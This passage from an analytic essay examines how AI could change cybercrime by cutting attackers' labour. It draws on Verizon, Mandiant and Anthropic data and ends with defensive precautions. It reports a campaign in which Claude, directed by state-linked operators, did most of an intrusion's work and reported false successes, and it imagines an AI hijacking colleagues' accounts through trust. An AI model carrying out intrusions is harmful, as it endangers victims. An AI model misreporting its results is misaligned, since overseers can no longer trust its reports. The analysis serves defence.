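The same facts allow a much less reassuring conclusion. If flaws, passwords and access are all easy to obtain, networks are already penetrable, and most avoid breaches because skilled intruders are few and busy.

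To support this, Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list in 2025, while about 4,000 of the flaws published that year were rated critical, 17 times as many. He attributes most of the gap to attackers not having enough time. The other reasons attackers use so few published flaws apply here too, but under any of these explanations, attackers did not run out of flaws to use.

Verizon found another sign that attackers have limited labour. When they have left a flaw alone for 30 days, the chance that they return to it within the next month drops by about half, and it keeps falling after that. Verizon attributes this to the work of writing exploits and maintaining the servers that search for victims, which attackers can do for only so many flaws at a time. It adds that AI could change this pattern by automating the work.

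Suppose a gang has ten skilled members who each work 170 hours a month, and an intrusion takes 100 hours of work. The gang can complete 17 intrusions a month. The table shows what happens when AI gives the gang more networks it can get into, or does more of the work inside them.

| Networks it can enter each month | Hours of human work per intrusion | Intrusions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 17 |
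| 10,000 | 100 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,700 |

A criminal gang that is short of people gains nothing from ten times as many ways into networks, but it can attack ten times as many victims if each intrusion takes a tenth of the work. Once an intrusion takes only an hour, the gang runs out of networks it already knows how to enter before it runs out of time, and new flaws begin to matter. So the sixth premise could be false for today's criminals but true for an attacker whose AI does nearly all the other work of an intrusion.

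For similar reasons, Chauvin expects AI-run intrusions, unlike AI-written exploits, to remain a problem after the flaws run out. He imagines malware that behaves like a competent, patient operator, coping with each machine's settings and writing convincing messages to everyone in the victim's address book. He guesses that AI-run intrusions may multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more, even with defences in place.

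Some writers on AI security argue that the main near-term danger is AI exploiting people's trust in one another, rather than finding new flaws. Large software makers have dealt with zero-days for decades and could probably patch ten or even a hundred times as many for a limited period, but there is no patch for that trust. A software engineer typically has access to many projects and accounts, and her colleagues will open a file from her without a second thought. An AI that took over her accounts could use them to take over those of two colleagues, then two colleagues of each, and so on. In the 15th round, it would take over more than 32,000 people's accounts, though in practice the circles of colleagues would overlap and slow it down.

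### How attackers have used AI so far

The available evidence fits the labour argument better than the idea that AI has given criminals new powers. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had sought help with about 15 different techniques. Most of these were well known, with a median of 55 existing malicious or security-testing programs that already did the same thing, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risks. However, the data cover only users Anthropic caught, and more careful attackers may have escaped its notice or used an open model.

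Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods these users sought help with, and exploiting flaws made up 32%. Yet phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's own data has barely moved. A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues suggests a reason. They sent phishing emails to 101 people, and 54% of those who received messages researched and written entirely by an AI clicked a link. Emails from human experts also got 54%, while generic phishing emails got 12%. The AI did no better than the experts, so it mainly saved them time.

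Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures". AI usually served as an assistant, but there was at least one exception. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Verizon describes as the first documented state-sponsored spying campaign carried out largely by AI. The operators, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government, directed Claude at about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, mostly with freely available hacking tools. Its reports included false successes, so people still needed to check its results.

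That campaign is a single case, reported by the company whose model the attackers used. But it illustrates the part of the work that Chauvin worries about, because the attackers gained less from any new flaw than from needing only a few people to supervise what would otherwise have taken a team.

### What ordinary precautions would still stop

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. It makes a stolen password much less useful and would spoil many brokers' offers. Of those offers, 44% were for VPNs, which staff use to connect to a company network from outside. But in one set of cloud data that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator's account with multi-factor authentication switched off.

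A second proof of identity doesn't protect against Fenwick's missing length check, because the overlong name causes damage before the server asks for a password. It also fails if somebody gives the proof away. Mandiant describes a group that phoned help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for changes to those employees' login settings. Another group persuaded employees to approve a malicious version of a legitimate program, which could then read the company's data.

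Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. It limits an intruder however she got in. If she controls the account of an employee who can open only his own team's files, she has to find another way to reach the rest. The near doubling of the price for an administrator's account suggests that intruders value skipping this step. Least privilege is tedious to maintain, though, because somebody has to decide what each account needs. Verizon found that companies providing services to others took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts.

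Staff can stop an intrusion by refusing a request or reporting it, but a company can't count on all of them noticing. In simulated email attacks the median click rate was 1.4%. If each of 50 employees has that chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.986^50 = 51%.

The rate was about 2% for phone calls and text messages, although that figure comes from only 35 simulated campaigns. A click does not necessarily let an attacker in, and fast reporting can limit the damage when it does.

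Fixed procedures are more dependable than employees' alertness. A help desk can respond to every request for a new password by calling the employee back on the number in the company's records. This works however convincing the caller sounds, so it should work against an AI that imitates the employee's voice, unless the intruder also controls the employee's phone. A company can also require a second person to approve large payments and any new program's access to its data.

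None of these precautions has to work every time to contain an AI that spreads from colleague to colleague. Suppose it tries two colleagues from each account it controls, and the precautions stop 60% of the attempts. Each account then leads to only 0.8 others on average, and the chain dies out after about

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

accounts, counting the first. If they stopped only 40%, each account would lead to 1.2 others, and the intrusion could keep growing until somebody noticed it or it ran out of people to deceive.
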